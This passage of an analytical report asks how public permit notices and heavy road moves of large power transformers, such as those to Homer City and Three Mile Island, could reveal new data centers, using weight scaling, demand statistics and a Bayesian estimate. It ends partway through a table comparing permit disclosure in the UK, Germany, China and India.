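The weight narrows the possibilities only slightly. If the transformer itself weighed 300,000 to 325,000 pounds, as estimated earlier, its rating could be about 110 to 280 MVA. The low figure comes from scaling up the 75 MVA generator transformer in the first table, and the high figure comes from scaling down the 300 MVA transmission unit. A 200 MVA data center transformer falls in that range, but so do many units for utilities and solar farms.

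A web search for the move, the road and the two counties finds no page that names the project, but it may still appear in grid filings. PJM, the regional grid operator, publishes planned transmission upgrades, and the Ohio Power Siting Board keeps case files on large power plants and high-voltage lines. An investigator would have to search both by county, then compare each candidate's location, voltage and planned completion date with the delivery.

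The notice still makes that search much easier because it places the site near a county line on one numbered highway. That leaves only a few miles of road to check, and the county's property records would show who owns the land. The invoices in the state's permit file might also name the owner.

The transfer points were easier to anticipate than the destinations. The four Ohio moves in the table began at Trader's World, Fairborn or Manchester, all of which crews had used for other heavy loads. Someone watching those places could notice a transformer waiting for its trailer, but would have to follow it or find the route to learn where it was going.

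### Which Homer City loads were transformers?

The Homer City deliveries had the most detailed notices in the table. The developer is building a gas-fired power station on the site of a retired coal plant. The station will initially supply 4,500 megawatts, including about 3,700 for data centers, according to Axios (2026).

On September 2, 2026, the local radio station WDAD published the delivery schedule in *More information released on deliveries to be made to Homer City* (2026). The hauler, Edwards Moving and Rigging, planned to move 20 pieces between September 14 and October 16. A second phase would begin on November 5 and a third on January 4. WDAD listed Sewickley as the start of the route, but later notices listed Schenley, another case of a confused place name.

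PennDOT, the state transportation department, then announced a two-day trip starting on September 29. WPXI's *Another superload scheduled to roll through several local counties* (2026) reported the plan on September 23. The load would leave the Armstrong Terminal in Schenley at 9 a.m. and take Route 66 to Delmont, then Route 22 toward Blairsville. The crew would stop at a staging area to install more equipment, set off again at 7 p.m. and finish the trip the next morning on two smaller roads. PennDOT also listed 12 tentative dates in October for more loads on the same route.

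WPXI's *Mega load trucks expected to disrupt traffic begin traveling on Wednesday* (2026) gave the parking place and the hours of a bridge closure for the first trip, on September 16. A photographer could have used these details to plan where and when to see the cargo. But the article did not identify the cargo, and neither did WDAD's reports of later trips: *Third superload delivery continues today*, *Two superloads on the road today for Homer City Energy Campus*, *Two runs for Homer City Generation will be made today* and *Edwards Moving and Rigging announces two deliveries to HC Energy Campus today* (all 2026).

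| Travel dates in 2026 | Load | Description of the cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 16–17 | First superload | "Equipment" |
| Sept. 29–30 | Third superload | "Equipment" |
| Oct. 20–21 | Superload | "Items" |
| Oct. 21 | Smaller load | "Items" |
| Oct. 26 | Smaller load | None |
| Oct. 26 | Trailer returning to the dock | Empty |
| Oct. 27–28 | Superload | None |
| Oct. 28 | "Significantly lighter" load | None |

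The notices therefore don't show which loads were transformers and which were generating equipment. WDAD's September 2 report described the deliveries collectively as "massive generating equipment," which suggests turbines and generators. The owner's announcements support that reading, because Homer City Redevelopment expected deliveries of seven GE Vernova gas turbines to begin later in 2026. Even if all seven turbines arrived in the first phase, each with one generator, they would account for only 14 of that phase's 20 pieces.

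Some of the other pieces could be transformers. At a power factor of 0.95, a 4,500-megawatt station needs about 4,740 MVA of transformer capacity to raise its generators' voltage, or roughly ten 500 MVA units. These could be among the smaller loads, arrive in a later phase or reach the site by another route.

The published weights and widths don't show whether the cargo is a transformer or a turbine. The hauler's engineer gave a range of 238,000 to 440,000 pounds in WPXI's *Engineer explains how months-long data center delivery could impact traffic* (2026), and both kinds of load can fall within it. In 2017 the same hauler moved three turbines weighing 375,000 pounds each to another Pennsylvania power station, according to Crane Briefing's *Edwards navigates nature in turbine transport* (2018), while the larger AES transformer weighed 369,400 pounds. The widths are also nearly the same, at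 16.48 feet for those turbines and 16 feet 6 inches for the Warren County transformer load. A clear photograph would be much more useful, because a transformer tank looks like a ribbed steel box and a turbine casing is rounded.

WPXI reported that the first vehicle carried more than 380 tons of equipment, but that was probably the combined weight of the vehicle and its cargo. The engineer put the cargo at no more than 220 tons, which is 58 percent of 380 and close to the cargo's usual share of the total weight in the Ohio transformer moves.

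The notices also make it easy to overcount deliveries. The empty trailer on October 26 was still so wide that Edwards warned drivers about it, and someone watching the road might have counted it as another load. A two-day superload and a one-day load could also arrive on the same date.

The site was already publicly known when WDAD published the delivery schedule. Almost 17 months earlier, on April 4, 2025, the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection had received Homer City Generation's application for an air permit, which gave the address and listed the seven large turbines and ten smaller ones. The notices added evidence of progress, because heavy equipment was now reaching the site. They also showed a delay or a change of plan, since loads were still traveling on October 28, 12 days after the first phase was due to end.

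State records could have revealed the moves earlier. By September 7, the hauler had been working with PennDOT and outside bridge engineers for seven or eight months, so PennDOT probably had correspondence about the loads by January or February, long before the public knew when they would travel.

WPXI called these "data center deliveries," which can mislead an observer because the known equipment was for the power station and PennDOT's notice listed only the power plant as the destination. Homer City Redevelopment planned to reuse the coal plant's transmission lines and substations, but it also began constructing a building for gas-insulated switchgear (high-voltage switches in sealed metal housings), according to Indiana County CEO's *U.S. Senator Dave McCormick meets with Homer City Generation leadership*. An observer could not tell from the loads alone how much of the electrical equipment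 was new.

### Three Mile Island and Calvert Cliffs

Constellation is restarting Unit 1 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and has a 20-year agreement to sell power to Microsoft. Combs (2026) reports in *Microsoft-backed Three Mile Island reboot meets data centre backlash* that the company released a video on August 19, 2026, of the first of three large transformers arriving at the site.

The transformer came from South Korea. According to *A single transformer weighing 250 tons crossed an ocean and a bay* (Albero Rojas, 2026), an article on a less established website that links to coverage by the Pennsylvania Capital-Star, it travelled by ship to Baltimore, by barge to Newark and by train to Middletown, Pennsylvania. A heavy hauler then carried it the last stretch at about 5 miles per hour and reached the plant on August 17, two days before Constellation released its video.

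If that account is right, state road permits would have shown very little of the journey. Like the transformer in Maryland's August 2025 notice, this one passed through the Port of Baltimore, but it left by barge instead of by road. Only the final trip from Middletown needed a heavy road vehicle.

Combs gives the weight as 262 tonnes, or about 289 US tons, while Albero Rojas gives 250 tons. Most likely, the transformer weighed 262 US tons, one outlet changed "tons" to "tonnes" without converting the figure, and the other rounded it down.

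That weight fits the transformer's purpose. Two of the three units will share the reactor's output and the third will be a spare, according to Albero Rojas. At a power factor of 0.95, the reactor's 835 megawatts require about 880 MVA, or 440 MVA for each working transformer. Scaling up the 300 MVA, 185-ton generator transformer in the first table by the 3/4 rule gives about 247 tons. The rule works well here because the observer already knows the transformer's purpose, and therefore which reference unit to use.

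The reported prices are harder to reconcile. Albero Rojas gives $9.88 million for the first unit and roughly $35 million for all three. Power Technology, citing Reuters, reports a $100 million order for a main transformer. The larger figure might include installation and other equipment, but neither source explains the difference.

Constellation, the owner, had publicized the delivery long in advance without giving a date. In 2025, World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart* reported that the new main transformers would arrive in 2026. Constellation had a reason to publicize them, since they showed investors and officials that the restart was making progress.

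An observer looking for an AI data center could easily misread this move, because following the transformer leads to a reactor that Microsoft is paying to bring back. Microsoft's energy executive said in Constellation's *Central Pennsylvania rallies in support of the Crane Clean Energy Center* that the company's agreement brings power back to the PJM grid, so the data centers may be many miles from the reactor.

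Constellation disclosed much less about a delivery to Calvert Cliffs, its working nuclear plant in Maryland. After a refueling shutdown, Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs refueling outage delivers close to 90 million in upgrades* (2026) mentioned a new 151-ton transformer that had come from Alabama and cost $4.8 million, but gave no travel date or route. The public learned the transformer's purpose and destination only after it was in place.

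### How often the notices gave the site, owner and purpose

In the counts below, an exact site means a named facility or a particular place on a named road. A purpose means a reason for the delivery beyond getting a transformer to a substation. The last column leaves out Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island because neither had a travel date published beforehand.

| Information | All nine moves | Seven moves with a date announced in advance |
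|---|---|---|
| Exact site | 6 | 4 |
| Named owner | 5 | 3 |
| Purpose | 3 | 1 |

All three moves with a stated purpose were to power stations. None of the three notices for moves to utility substations gave the utility's reason for needing the transformer. Homer City was the only move connected to a data center on the same site, and that project was already public. No notice in the table revealed a previously unknown data center.

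These counts overstate disclosure because they leave out unannounced moves. If agencies and companies publicized only half of all moves, the share with a published exact site would fall from 67 percent to 33 percent. The share they actually publicize is unknown, but most of Pennsylvania's superloads, about 1,500 a year as of 2014, probably received far less attention than the ones to Homer City.

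The sample also favors heavy transformers. Every transformer in the table weighed about 150 tons or more, which is above the earlier weight estimates for data center units rated at 84 and 200 MVA. Lighter units sometimes get a notice, as AES's 118-ton transformer did. All nine moves were in Ohio, Pennsylvania or Maryland, so the sample leaves out Virginia and Texas, where developers have built many of the country's largest data centers.

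## How many heavy moves lead to a new substation or a data center?

In 2019, American buyers received about two large power transformers a day, mostly to replace or modernize old equipment. The nine published moves are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. Data centers have since become a bigger source of demand, but their share has to be estimated.

### Two or three large transformers a day

The best count comes from *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2021), a report by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2019, American factories made 137 transformers rated above 100 MVA, and buyers imported another 617. After a few exports, 750 stayed in the country. That year was typical of 2015 to 2019, when factories made about 130 units a year and imports ranged from roughly 500 to 700.

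Many data center transformers are too small for that count. In the 10 to 100 MVA class, which includes Edsall's 84 MVA units and the 56 MVA units in Indiana, factories made 1,640 transformers in 2019 and buyers imported 594. Subtracting 99 exports leaves 2,135, or almost six a day. To catch every delivery of this kind, an observer would have to sort through nearly four times as many transformers as one watching only for the largest.

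No newer count of units appears to be public. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024) measures demand in MVA and covers only transformers rated at 60 MVA or more. American consumption of these rose from 148,271 MVA in 2021 to 175,750 MVA in 2023. Assuming the average unit was between 150 and 250 MVA, buyers received about 700 to 1,200 transformers in 2023, or two to three a day.

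Demand has probably grown since then. Hubbell, an electrical equipment supplier, said data center purchases had risen 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). That figure covers electrical equipment in general, so purchases of large transformers may have grown faster or slower.

A transformer's origin affects how easily an outsider can follow it. About 80 percent of large power transformers still come from abroad, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), which cites the research firm Wood Mackenzie. But Mexico supplied 202 of the 617 units imported in 2019, and the public customs manifests leave out any that came by land, as well as all American-made units. Walton's *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (2026) reports that a Mississippi plant will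 make units of 10 to 160 MVA, a range that includes Edsall's.

The number of transformers is only a rough guide to the number of road moves. A transformer that goes by road to a dock and again by road from a railroad siding makes two road moves. One that arrives by barge beside a power station may hardly use public roads.

### Destinations that look alike on the road

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that demand came largely from replacing and modernizing aging equipment, but it gave no percentage. This is plausible, since the U.S. Department of Energy put the average age of installed large transformers at 38 to 40 years in 2014, and the bureau gives their average lifespan as 30 to 40 years.

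Some transformers are spares, which a utility may store for years and then move again. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) describes voluntary programs through which utilities share spare equipment, so a spare can end up in another company's substation. Some utilities also have mobile substations on flatbed trailers that they can send to a site temporarily after a transformer fails. A passer-by could mistake one for a delivery to a new site.

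The Trade Commission's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of large transformers that goes to new power stations. Developers added 30,500 megawatts of large power stations in 2022. At a power factor of 0.95, these needed about 32,100 MVA of transformers to raise their voltage, or 18 percent of that year's consumption of large transformers. Wind and solar farms added about 20,000 megawatts a year between 2018 and 2022, which by the same method accounts for roughly 12 percent of consumption. Both percentages may be too high, because some wind and solar farms use transformers below the commission's 60 MVA threshold.

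A similar estimate for data centers requires a guess about how much developers build each year. By the earlier calculations, a 1,000-megawatt campus needs 1,400 to 1,900 MVA of transformers, including spare capacity. If developers connect 10,000 megawatts of data centers a year, they need 14,000 to 19,000 MVA, or 8 to 11 percent of 2023 consumption.

| Destination | New substation? | Share of large-transformer demand |
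|---|---|---|
| Existing substation, to replace an old unit | No | The largest source in 2019, but no percentage |
| Existing substation, to add capacity | No | Unknown |
| Storage, as a spare | No | Unknown |
| New utility substation | Yes | Unknown |
| New power station | Usually | About 18%, including about 12% for wind and solar |
| New factory | Often | Unknown |
| New data center | Usually | About 8–11%, if developers connect 10,000 megawatts a year |

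Data centers also create demand for transformers that this table counts under other categories. A utility that connects several data center campuses may need larger transformers at an existing substation many miles away, and following one of those transformers would not lead an observer to a data center.

### Other cargo in the permit data

Transformers are rare even among the heaviest loads. The Washington State Department of Transportation's (WSDOT) *Superload applications and permits* gives annual counts, and TxDMV's *Oversize/Overweight Permits Issued by Quarter* (2025) gives totals for every kind of oversize or overweight permit in Texas. The table also includes a count from GAO's *Transportation Safety* (2015) and the Pennsylvania and West Virginia figures from the 2014 state survey.

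| State | Period | Permits counted | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Fiscal 2021 to early 2025 | All oversize and overweight | About 718,000 |
| Indiana | 2013 | All overweight | 231,133 |
| West Virginia | As of 2014 | Superloads, from 120,000 pounds | About 35,000 |
| Washington | 2022 | Superloads, from 200,000 pounds or by size | 4,077 |
| Washington | 2023 | Superloads, from 200,000 pounds or by size | 2,292 |
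| Pennsylvania | As of 2014 | Superloads, from 201,000 pounds or by size | About 1,500 |

If the 750 transformers of 2019 had gone to the 50 states in equal numbers, Washington would have received 15. That is fewer than one transformer for every 150 superload permits the state issued in 2023. The real number could easily be two or three times higher or lower, but transformers would still account for a small minority of the permits.

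A rise or fall in a state's superload permits is useless as a measure of substation construction, because wind turbine shipments can outweigh any change in the number of transformers. Washington issued 1,785 fewer superload permits in 2023 than in 2022, and WSDOT links the drop to fewer wind projects bound for Oregon through the ports of Longview and Vancouver. The drop was more than twice the whole country's 2019 count of transformers above 100 MVA.

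Washington State's method of counting permit applications offers a way to find clusters of heavy moves. The state separates regular applications, for a single load such as an excavator, from project applications, which can cover many loads. In 2023 it received 599 regular applications and 474 project applications. Seven transformers for one campus could appear as a single project, so requesting only the project applications that involve electrical equipment would leave far fewer records to search than requesting every permit.

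Like turbines, refinery equipment can weigh as much as a transformer. WSDOT mentions girders and refinery components among its project loads. The refinery module that ExxonMobil tested in Idaho had a gross weight of 508,804 pounds, within 3 percent of the transformer load bound for US 68 in Ohio.

A cluster of heavy loads can also carry something other than transformers, as happened at Intel's chip plant in New Albany, Ohio. In August 2024 the Ohio Department of Transportation announced the 15th of nearly two dozen superloads for the site. The four loads that weighed more than 900,000 pounds each were cold boxes, which process air for chipmaking. The last of these weighed 916,000 pounds, a little less than the vehicle that took a transformer to Klickitat County, Washington. Its height was a better clue, at about 23 feet compared with 16 to 20 feet for the Ohio transformer loads.

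The cold boxes would have been poor evidence that new high-voltage equipment was coming to New Albany. An observer who knew only the weights and the shared destination might have concluded that Intel was building an enormous substation. A chip plant does need a large electrical connection, so the guess about new equipment might still have been right.

### How two clues change the odds

Suppose an observer has confirmed that a load is a large transformer and then learns two more things. At least three identical units are going to the same site within a year, and an old satellite image shows that the site had no substation two years ago. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the site is a data center:

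$$P(\text{data center} \mid \text{both clues}) = \frac{p_D \, a_D \, b_D}{\sum_i p_i \, a_i \, b_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all large transformers that go to destination type $i$, and $D$ means data centers. For a transformer going to type $i$, $a_i$ is the chance that it is one of at least three identical units, and $b_i$ is the chance that its site had no earlier substation. The formula assumes that, within each type of destination, one clue doesn't make the other more likely.

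The starting shares for power stations and data centers come from the estimates above. All the other inputs are assumptions chosen to be plausible. The last two columns are results.

| Destination | Starting share | Three identical units | No earlier substation | Share after learning of identical units | Share after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing substation or spare | 55% | 5% | 2% | 15% | Under 1% |
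| New utility substation | 12% | 20% | 95% | 13% | 18% |
| New power station | 18% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 34% |
| New factory | 5% | 30% | 80% | 8% | 9% |
| New data center | 10% | 60% | 80% | 33% | 38% |

For data centers, the calculation is 10 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 4.8. The same calculation for all five rows gives a total of about 12.7, so the data center share is 4.8 ÷ 12.7, or 38 percent.

The clues raise the chance that the transformer is going to a new site from 45 percent to more than 99 percent. But the chance that it is going to a data center is still below 50 percent, because solar farms, gas plants and new utility substations are also built on empty land and can also need several identical units.

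Both clues favor a data center mainly by ruling out existing substations, which an observer can only do once. An observer who lumps all the other destinations together, works out how strongly each clue favors a data center over that group, and multiplies the two results would count that effect twice and get 54 percent, which is too high.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting share for data centers. In the next table, that share varies while the other destinations stay in the same proportions to one another.

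| Assumed starting share for data centers | Chance of a data center after both clues |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 30% | 70% |

A starting share of 2 percent might suit a state with few data centers, and 30 percent might suit northern Virginia. The national share could also have changed quickly. If it was 10 percent, and data centers then bought 80 percent more large transformers while everyone else bought the same number, it would now be about 17 percent. The 80 percent increase is in line with Hubbell's figure for electrical equipment.

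The assumptions about power stations matter almost as much. If power stations received identical units as often as data centers do, the 38 percent would fall to 28. If the observer could rule out a power station, for example because the site has no turbines, solar panels or gas pipeline, the figure would rise to 58. Inspecting the site for an hour could therefore be more informative than waiting a month for another transformer.

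### What an observer can conclude

An unidentified superload is almost useless as a clue. In Washington, about one superload in 150 might be a large transformer, and one large transformer in ten might be going to a data center, so roughly one superload in 1,500 would be a large transformer going to a data center.

A single load that is definitely a transformer is more useful, if the observer knows where it is going. In the worked example, learning only that the site had no earlier substation raises the chance of a new site from 45 to 97 percent, but the chance of a data center rises only to 21 percent. A transformer going to an existing substation may still be part of an expansion to serve a data center, but the move alone is weak evidence of that.

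A cluster of identical transformers is better evidence of a large project and helps an observer estimate its size. Four 200 MVA units could carry 760 megawatts at a power factor of 0.95, or 570 if one is a spare. But a cluster does not always mean a new site. Three Mile Island's owner, for example, ordered three large transformers for a reactor built decades ago.

A missing move is the hardest case to interpret, because the project may be late or the observer may have missed the delivery. Late projects are common. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of equipment and skilled labor, along with local opposition, threaten even prominent projects. Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity to come online as planned. Waiting for a transformer can also delay a project, and the Climate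 Leadership Council puts the average wait at two and a half years.

Suppose a data center was due to receive one transformer by now, and an observer starts by assuming a 55 percent chance that it arrived, a figure borrowed from the middle of the Goldman Sachs range. Seeing nothing lowers that chance to 46 percent if the observer would notice 30 percent of such deliveries, and to 11 percent if the observer would notice 90 percent. Seeing no delivery is therefore weak evidence that none happened unless someone has been watching the right siding or road closely, and some sites don't need a conspicuous delivery.

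Seven transformers bound for the same campus would probably use the same siding and roads, often at the same time of night, so an observer who missed the first would be likely to miss the others too. If the chance of noticing each delivery were independent, an observer who notices 30 percent of deliveries would have an 8 percent chance of missing all seven, and seeing none would lower the probability that they had arrived from 55 to 9 percent. With a shared route and schedule, seeing none would lower it by less.

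## Which new sites would produce no conspicuous move?

Some new sites never receive a conspicuously heavy load by road, so even someone who watched every route could miss them. A single transformer that needs only a routine permit can supply roughly 20 to 30 megawatts in Ohio and 60 to 85 in Texas. A larger site can use several of these, take delivery by rail or water, use transformers already in place, or generate its own power.

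### How small is too small to notice?

The superload limit is a reasonable dividing line, because most states don't require a route survey or bridge analysis for a lighter load. Converting that limit into megawatts requires real shipping weights for transformers below 100 MVA, and few are public. Some examples come from TDI Group, which lists used transformers from electric arc furnaces. In its listings, the core, windings, tank and fittings weigh 84,000 pounds for a 27.5 MVA unit and 158,600 pounds for a 93 MVA unit. A 90 MVA unit ships at 193,333 pounds without oil.

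The next table assumes that the transformer makes up 60 percent of the gross vehicle weight, as in the Ohio moves. The low end of each range comes from applying the 3/4 rule to the 27.5 MVA unit, and the high end from applying it to the 93 MVA unit.

| Weight limit | Gross vehicle weight (pounds) | Heaviest transformer below it (pounds) | Rating (MVA) | Power at a 0.95 power factor (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
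| No overweight permit | 80,000 | 48,000 | 13–19 | 12–18 |
| Below an Ohio superload | 120,000 | 72,000 | 22–32 | 21–30 |
| Below a Pennsylvania superload | 201,000 | 121,000 | 45–65 | 43–62 |
| Below a Texas superheavy load | 254,300 | 153,000 | 61–88 | 58–84 |

These figures may be too high for a data center. A furnace transformer delivers a very high current at less than 1,000 volts, while a substation transformer connected to a 230 kV line needs much more insulation. Scaling down from the 75 MVA generator transformer in the first table, which weighs 220,000 pounds, would lower the Texas limit to about 46 MVA. Height can also make a light transformer a superload. The 90 MVA furnace unit is 20 feet tall when assembled, and Ohio's limit for the whole vehicle is 14 feet 6 inches, so a crew would have to remove many of the unit's parts to stay below it.

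The weight limit applies to each transformer, not to the whole site. Each set of transformers in the next table can carry the full load with one out of service.

| Site | Capacity needed (MVA) | Possible set of transformers | Superload by weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10.5 | Two of 12 MVA | No, and probably no overweight permit |
| 50 MW | 53 | Three of 28 MVA | Possibly in Ohio, but not in Pennsylvania or Texas |
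| 100 MW | 105 | Three of 56 MVA | Yes in Ohio, possibly in Pennsylvania, not in Texas |
| 500 MW | 526 | Four of 200 MVA | Yes in all three states |
| 500 MW | 526 | Eleven of 56 MVA | Same as for 100 MW |

A 10-megawatt site might not need its own substation. It could take power from the local network through several distribution transformers, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Benefits of Using Mobile Transformers and Mobile Substations* (2006) describes as commodity items of up to 5 MVA.

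A 500-megawatt site needs little extra metal if it uses smaller transformers. Scaled from the 300 MVA transmission unit, eleven 56 MVA transformers would weigh about 530 tons in total, against 500 for four 200 MVA units. Smaller units are heavier for their rating, but the site needs less spare capacity because each failure removes less of the total. The main drawback is the need for more switches, foundations, connections and land.

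Transformers of this size are ordinary industrial equipment. Prolec GE's *Power Transformers*, a sales brochure, lists a 70 MVA unit for a polyethylene plant and a 50 MVA unit for a Wisconsin paper mill. The 70 MVA unit steps 230 kV down to 34.5 kV, the same voltages as at Edsall.

### Single-phase units and the recovery transformer

A buyer can buy three single-phase units instead of one three-phase transformer. By the 3/4 rule, each unit weighs about 44 percent as much as the three-phase transformer, so the set needs about 32 percent more metal. The set also takes up more space, but the owner can replace a single unit if one phase fails, and can keep a much smaller spare.

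The US government tested an extreme version of this design, the Recovery Transformer or RecX, as an emergency replacement for transformers that connect 345 kV and 138 kV lines. These are the country's most common high-voltage type, at 689 of 1,547 units, according to EPRI's *The Role of Recovery Transformers in an Integrated HILF Event Strategy* (2012). EPRI, a nonprofit research institute for the power industry, worked on the project with the Department of Homeland Security, the manufacturer ABB and the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy.

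The trial began at ABB's plant in St. Louis on the morning of March 12, 2012. Workers drained three 200 MVA single-phase transformers and loaded two onto ordinary low trailers and the third onto a special one. Six flatbed trucks carried the other parts, and three tankers carried the oil. The transformers reached Houston, 900 miles away, late the next afternoon. A crew of 35 assembled them, and they began carrying load five days and ten hours after the trial started, according to T&D World's *Ready to Roll* (2013). EPRI estimated that a conventional replacement would take four weeks.

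The road permits took hours instead of weeks because states did not need to study roads and bridges for loads of this size. T&D World gives the weight of each unit as 125,000 pounds, about half the 225,000 to 250,000 pounds that EPRI gives for a conventional single-phase unit. ABB's *Novel Concept for Flexible and Resilient Large Power Transformers* (2018) later gave a lower figure of 45 tons, or 90,000 pounds. The higher figure may include the trailer, since EPRI's target was about 120,000 pounds with the trailer. By either figure, the loaded truck would exceed 120,000 pounds, so it would be a superload in Ohio.

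Together, the three units can carry 570 megawatts at a power factor of 0.95, but a data center could not simply install a set in place of its usual transformers. RecX is an autotransformer, in which the two voltages share part of one winding. That saves the most metal when the voltages are close together. For a change from 345 to 138 kV, a 200 MVA autotransformer needs only about as much core and winding as an ordinary transformer of

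$$200 \times \left(1 - \frac{138}{345}\right) = 120 \text{ MVA}$$

For a change from 230 to 34.5 kV, the same formula gives 170 MVA, so most of the saving disappears.

RecX was slightly less efficient than a conventional transformer. EPRI reports an efficiency of 99.78 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for a conventional unit, though ABB's 2018 report gives only 99 percent, the project's original goal. The larger problem was impedance, a transformer's internal opposition to current. RecX had twice the impedance of the three transformers working beside it, so more of the current went through them. In its first year and a half, it never carried more than half its rated load.

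ABB expected its recovery transformer design to last 5 to 10 years, compared with about 40 for a permanent transformer. The prototype was still in service in late 2015, according to *Prototype Recovery Transformer and Ballistic Protection Solutions Offer Practical Solutions* (Stiegemeier, 2016), an article by the ABB engineer who led its development.

ABB's 2018 study proposed a permanent transformer built from smaller modules. Twelve standard modules, each weighing less than 42 tons, could form transformers of 100 to 600 MVA, which would usually need nine modules each. ABB estimated that installation would rise from about 15 percent of the initial cost to 30 percent, and that the modules would need more steel, oil and space. In most of its 30 test cases, the design was still worth buying once ABB counted the cost of a long blackout. Avoiding that cost matters less to a new site, which has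 no service to restore.

These designs are still mostly experimental. According to Pereira, the Department of Energy chose nine projects in December 2024 to share more than $20 million for prototypes and field tests of flexible, modular and other new transformers.

### Mobile and site-assembled transformers

Utilities use mobile transformers, which are permanently mounted on trailers, during repairs and emergencies. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a typical 25 MVA unit weighs 95,000 pounds with its trailer and switches, and a 100 MVA unit weighs 150,000. These units are light for their power ratings, but most mobile units are rated below 50 MVA, and most still need special permits.

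A mobile unit can be running in 12 to 24 hours, but it costs about three times as much as a fixed transformer, partly because the price includes the trailer and switches. It also loses about 1.5 percent of its power at full load, against less than 0.5 percent for a fixed one. For a 25 MVA unit at full load, the difference is at least 0.24 megawatts, or about 2,100 megawatt-hours a year, worth $210,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilities have still used mobile units, sometimes for several years, to supply new developments whose permanent substations were late. A new data center could therefore start running before its permanent transformers arrived.

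Japanese manufacturers build and test very large transformers at the factory, take apart the core, windings and tank, and reassemble them at the site. *Large-capacity Disassembled-transport Transformers* (Sampei and Kinouchi, 2000) describes how Hitachi did this. Workers sealed the windings in plastic film to keep out moisture and put up a temporary clean room with a folding roof, through which a crane lowered the parts. Air conditioning kept the humidity below 50 percent.

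Shipping a 1,000 MVA, 500 kV transformer in parts reduced the transport weight to a quarter of that of a conventional single-phase unit, so the parts could travel on standard low trailers. The assembled three-phase transformer took up 30 percent less space than three single-phase ones. Hitachi used the method for two 400 MVA transformers at a Japanese substation.

Manufacturers have now assembled hundreds of transformers this way, some rated above 1,500 MVA, with a very low failure rate, according to CIGRE's technical brochure on building, repairing and testing transformers on site. CIGRE is an international association of power engineers. The drawback is that the buyer needs the clean room, heavy lifting equipment, a final drying process and often more tests at the site. A temporary building and a crane would also be visible from outside for much longer than a passing truck. *Innovative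 Technology of Site Assembly Transformer* (2026) describes adapting the method for new regions where roads and bridges are too weak for standard units.

### Private sidings, docks and existing transformers

A site with its own railroad siding can receive even a very heavy transformer without using a public road. The crew slides it off the railcar onto a transporter and drives it across private land to the pad. The move would need no road permit, escort or closure, and the main record would be the railroad's private clearance file. Delivery to a private dock would also leave no road records, although an observer might still track the ship or towboat.

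A site near a track or port often still needs a conspicuous road move. A 290-ton transformer for Japan's Nakoso power station traveled by road from the factory to one port, by sea to another and then by road again, according to Hitachi. The sea leg shortened the road trip, but the load was still more than 9 meters (30 feet) high on its vehicle, and the route needed work to protect buried objects. Constellation's transformer for Three Mile Island also needed a heavy hauler for the last stretch.

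A data center that builds a rail siding pays for track it would hardly use once its transformers had arrived. A former factory or coal plant may already have a siding. It may also have transformers that can serve a new customer, in which case none need to be delivered.

Old transformers may have the wrong output voltage or too little capacity, and many are near the end of their lives. In 2014, 70 percent of large American transformers were at least 25 years old, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. A site can also avoid a delivery by using spare capacity at a nearby utility substation, but a large campus is likely to need more than is available, as Dominion found in Stafford County, Virginia.

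### Sites that generate their own power

A power station beside a data center can supply it without a high-voltage substation if neither needs a connection to the transmission grid, because power stations generate electricity at about the voltage that local networks use. Large industrial sites have done this for decades. The U.S. Department of Energy noted in 2006 that a refinery or chemical plant could easily need more than 100 MVA but would often generate its own electricity.

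The owner has to buy fuel, obtain air permits and, with no grid backup, install spare generators. If the owner later adds a large grid connection, the site will probably need large power transformers.

On-site generation often replaces one conspicuous load with another. The gas turbines that Edwards moved to a Pennsylvania power station in 2017 weighed 375,000 pounds each, three times as much as a RecX unit. Small generators are much easier to carry, but a large site needs many of them. When flooding cut power in downtown Chicago, one company supplied 35 diesel generators with a total output of 15 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site would need more than 230 generators of that size. Modern data centers can use larger engines, which require fewer but heavier deliveries.

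Homer City needs both turbines and transformers. An observer who watched only for transformers could have missed the turbines, which were good evidence of a large new power supply.

### How common is each case?

No public statistics show how large data centers built in 2025 and 2026 receive their power equipment, so the judgments below are based on a few documented sites and the cost of each option.

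| Case | Evidence from data centers | Likely frequency at large US data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers below 100 MVA | Edsall and the Indiana substation | Common |
| Banks of single-phase units | None found | Uncommon |
| RecX or modular transformers | None found | Very rare |
| Mobile transformers | None found | Occasional, as a temporary supply |
| Assembly on site from smaller parts | None found | Very rare |
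| Private siding or dock | None found | Uncommon |
| Existing transformers only | None found | Uncommon, especially above 100 MW |
| On-site generation | Homer City | Unknown, but it includes at least one very large site |

The evidence is strongest for sites with smaller transformers. Of the three data center projects with known transformer ratings, only the one in Plano, Illinois, has a unit above 100 MVA. Three projects are too few to estimate a percentage, but they include a 672 MVA substation, so smaller transformers are not limited to small sites.

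Whether those transformers stand out depends on the state. If the low weight estimates are right, units like those at Edsall and in Indiana would be superloads in Ohio but not superheavy in Texas. Someone who requested only records of superheavy permits in Texas could therefore miss a campus of several hundred megawatts, even if all its transformers arrived by road.

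## Do the same traces exist outside the United States?

Mostly the same traces exist elsewhere, but officials publish different parts of the record. British utilities and councils often announce deliveries weeks ahead. Germany's permit system shows a case only to registered users. Chinese media report some spectacular moves, usually during or after the trip. On paper, India's rules require the most disclosure, because the road ministry must post permission letters online.

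Weights in this section are in metric tons, each equal to about 1.1 US tons. The weight limits in the table apply to the loaded vehicle.

| | United Kingdom | Germany | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the permit? | National road agency, for the heaviest loads | One of many local authorities | The province where the trip starts, if it crosses a provincial border | National road ministry, for National Highways |
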